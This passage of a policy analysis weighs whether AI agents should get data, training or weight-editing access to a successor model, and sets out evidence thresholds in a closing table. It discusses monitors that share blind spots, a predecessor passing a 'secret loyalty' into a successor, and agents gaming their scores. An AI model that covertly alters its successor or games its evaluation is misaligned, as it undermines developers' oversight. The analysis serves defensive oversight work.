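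These changes make a transmission test on a production copy more expensive but safer to approve. The test can use isolation and a stop control that the developer already maintains. The stop control can't undo changes to the model, so the evaluators still need a copy of the weights saved before the test.

### The case for granting access

Testing the upper limit of how much of a preference agents could pass on requires giving them the strongest access. If a developer plans to let agents run training jobs, a data-only test can't measure that limit. Chen and colleagues' agents closed several times as much of the gap on sycophancy when they could choose the training method, which is some evidence that the level of access matters.

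Trials on small models are also cheap. A test needs four groups to separate instructed from uninstructed transmission. With five runs per group and one agent working 48 hours on each run, the agents would cost 20 × 48 × $4 = $3,840, at the roughly $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for each agent. Computing time for training would be extra. With 20 runs per group, the agents would cost $15,360. A production model would cost far more to train, which is a good reason to find most of the faults in the test's design on a small one.

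The broadest argument for granting access is that alignment research may fall behind if agents speed up only the rest of AI development. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* that it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. According to Raj, safety work at Anthropic used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power, so these figures don't measure effort well. Still, they suggest that agents already do a substantial amount of safety work, some of which will involve training models.

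This argument supports giving agents access to research models more than to the successor that a developer will release. An agent can find a better training method on a copy, and people can then apply the method to the real successor. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was small and could have been due to chance, so this approach may lose some of the benefit, but people still make the final change.

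### The case against

A direct weight change leaves no data set to review. OpenAI's guidelines rely partly on such reviews, calling for both agents and people to check the training data, according to The Indian Express. After a direct edit, reviewers have only a table of changed numbers, which nobody can read the way they would read a training example.

The strength of this objection depends on how the agent produced the edit. If a short script calculates a direction from two sets of texts and adds it to one layer, reviewers can read the script and both sets. They can also subtract the edit exactly, which isn't possible with a training example that the successor has already learned from. If the agent searched through thousands of small changes and kept those that raised a score, reviewers learn very little from the script. Reviewers of training data can also miss a preference, as they would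 have in the dolphin and cheese experiments.

A more serious risk is that errors will pass to later models, since the successor may write data, grade answers or monitor training for the next model. If each generation kept 80% of an unintended preference, about half of it would remain after three generations (0.8³ = 0.51), assuming nobody notices the preference and nothing reinforces it. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to keep track of everything a model contributed to, such as data and grades, so that they can remove the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned. The same record should include any changes a predecessor makes to its successor's weights.

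Errors could be harder to catch if the model checking the work shares weaknesses with the model that did it. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful changes would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if they tended to miss the same ones. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises a related worry, that a capable model could distort the research its developers depend on without doing anything dramatic. A monitor from a different model family would probably help, and so would having people review a random sample of changes in addition to those a monitor flags.

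Some of the danger could come from people who have tampered with the predecessor. A model has a "secret loyalty" when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, who call for research on whether existing defences can detect and remove such loyalties. A predecessor with a secret loyalty might use its access to the successor's weights to interfere with training and pass the loyalty on. No one has shown that this would work, and the results on harmless goals suggest that exact transmission is hard. Still, a developer should know where a predecessor came from and who has trained it before letting it change a production model.

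Developers also guard production weights closely. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work with Astra, a model it thought might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Every extra copy of such a model must be protected too. An agent can start training jobs through a service without seeing the weights, but it usually has to read them to edit them by formula. Permission to edit is therefore a greater security risk than permission to train, even if the resulting changes are smaller.

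### Failures that the tests may miss

Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which letting one AI train another for alignment could fail. The first is that some failures have no benchmark. They may be new, or they may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test but become dangerous in a stronger successor. An automated researcher then has no score to improve. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar problem at OpenAI, where staff used a long-running model internally and found failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned and then restored limited access.

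Even a test for the right failure can miss it if it is rare. If a side effect appears in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. Evaluators would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A clean result on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence about a model that will hold millions of conversations.

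Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as the failures get harder. Their agents could train a small model in half an hour and score it immediately, so each could make up to 96 attempts in 48 hours. If a failure appeared only after three days of continuous work, an agent would get about ten attempts in a month. Feedback on capability is often easier to get, so capability could improve faster than alignment does.

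The last failure Chen and colleagues describe is that the automated researcher games its score. They report that few of their agents tried to cheat, but add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A developer therefore can't use the low rate of cheating to predict how a model with a strong motive to pass on its own goals would behave.

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets errors through. Chen and colleagues consider their own work safer because they use a benchmark rather than a person's opinion to decide whether a fix worked. Installing a goal falls between these two cases. If the goal is a preference for ending documents with a summary, anyone can count how many documents end with one. It is much harder to judge whether the successor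 holds the preference or has only learned a habit, and harder still to establish that nothing else changed. Examiners who don't know the target goal can help, but they often miss details even when they have both versions of the model.

In a transmission test, the score for the target goal is the easiest result to supervise but the least useful for deciding whether to grant access. A developer should give more weight to the side effects, the hidden tests and the record of what the predecessor did.

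### Choosing the weakest access that answers the question

Testing a predecessor with limited access sometimes makes it unnecessary to grant more. If a predecessor can pass on a goal by writing training data, one with stronger access and the same resources could do so too. The developer then needs to test stronger access only to learn how precise or durable the installed goal could be. If the predecessor fails when it can only write data, it might still succeed by running the training itself, so the developer would learn more from testing stronger access.

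Refusing access to the most capable model may hinder research less than it seems. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2% in a week. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, but it doesn't show that those experiments answered the same questions. To study transmission, researchers can use a smaller model to check whether the procedure and the scoring work, but they need a copy of the real successor to measure how strongly it takes up a goal.

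The evidence required should increase with the model's importance as well as with the level of access. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed a similar principle for the whole industry in November, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The proposal's first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The same condition makes sense for weight access, because a developer that can't monitor the successor can't tell whether the predecessor changed it safely.

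The table below applies this reasoning to the requests a developer is most likely to receive. Its recommendations follow from the evidence above and are not any company's policy.

| Model at stake | Access requested | Evidence needed first | Weaker access that could answer the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | Any method, including edits and merges | Isolated environment, full log of changes, final tests that the agent can't see | Data-only access, if agents will only ever write data |
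| Isolated copy of a production model | Writing data | The procedure works on at least two small models | A small open model, if the question is only whether the test design works |
| Isolated copy of a production model | Running training jobs | A data-only result on the same copy, monitoring that can stop a run, side-effect tests able to detect small losses | The agent chooses from methods that people have reviewed, and fixed code runs them |
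| Isolated copy of a production model | Editing or merging weights | A fine-tuning result for comparison, security approval to read the weights, proof that staff can restore the original | The agent writes a script, and staff review and run it |
| Successor that will be released | Writing data | A trial on an isolated copy, review of the data, a record of which model wrote it | The agent suggests topics and formats, and people or another model family write the examples |
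| Successor that will be released | Running training jobs | A safety case that several people can veto, repeated trials on copies, independent checks for side effects and persistence | The agent prepares the job, and a person who understands it approves and starts it |
| Successor that will be released | Editing or merging weights | More than anyone has published so far, including a reliable way to find unintended changes | The agent makes the edit on a copy, and people reproduce the useful effect with reviewed training data |
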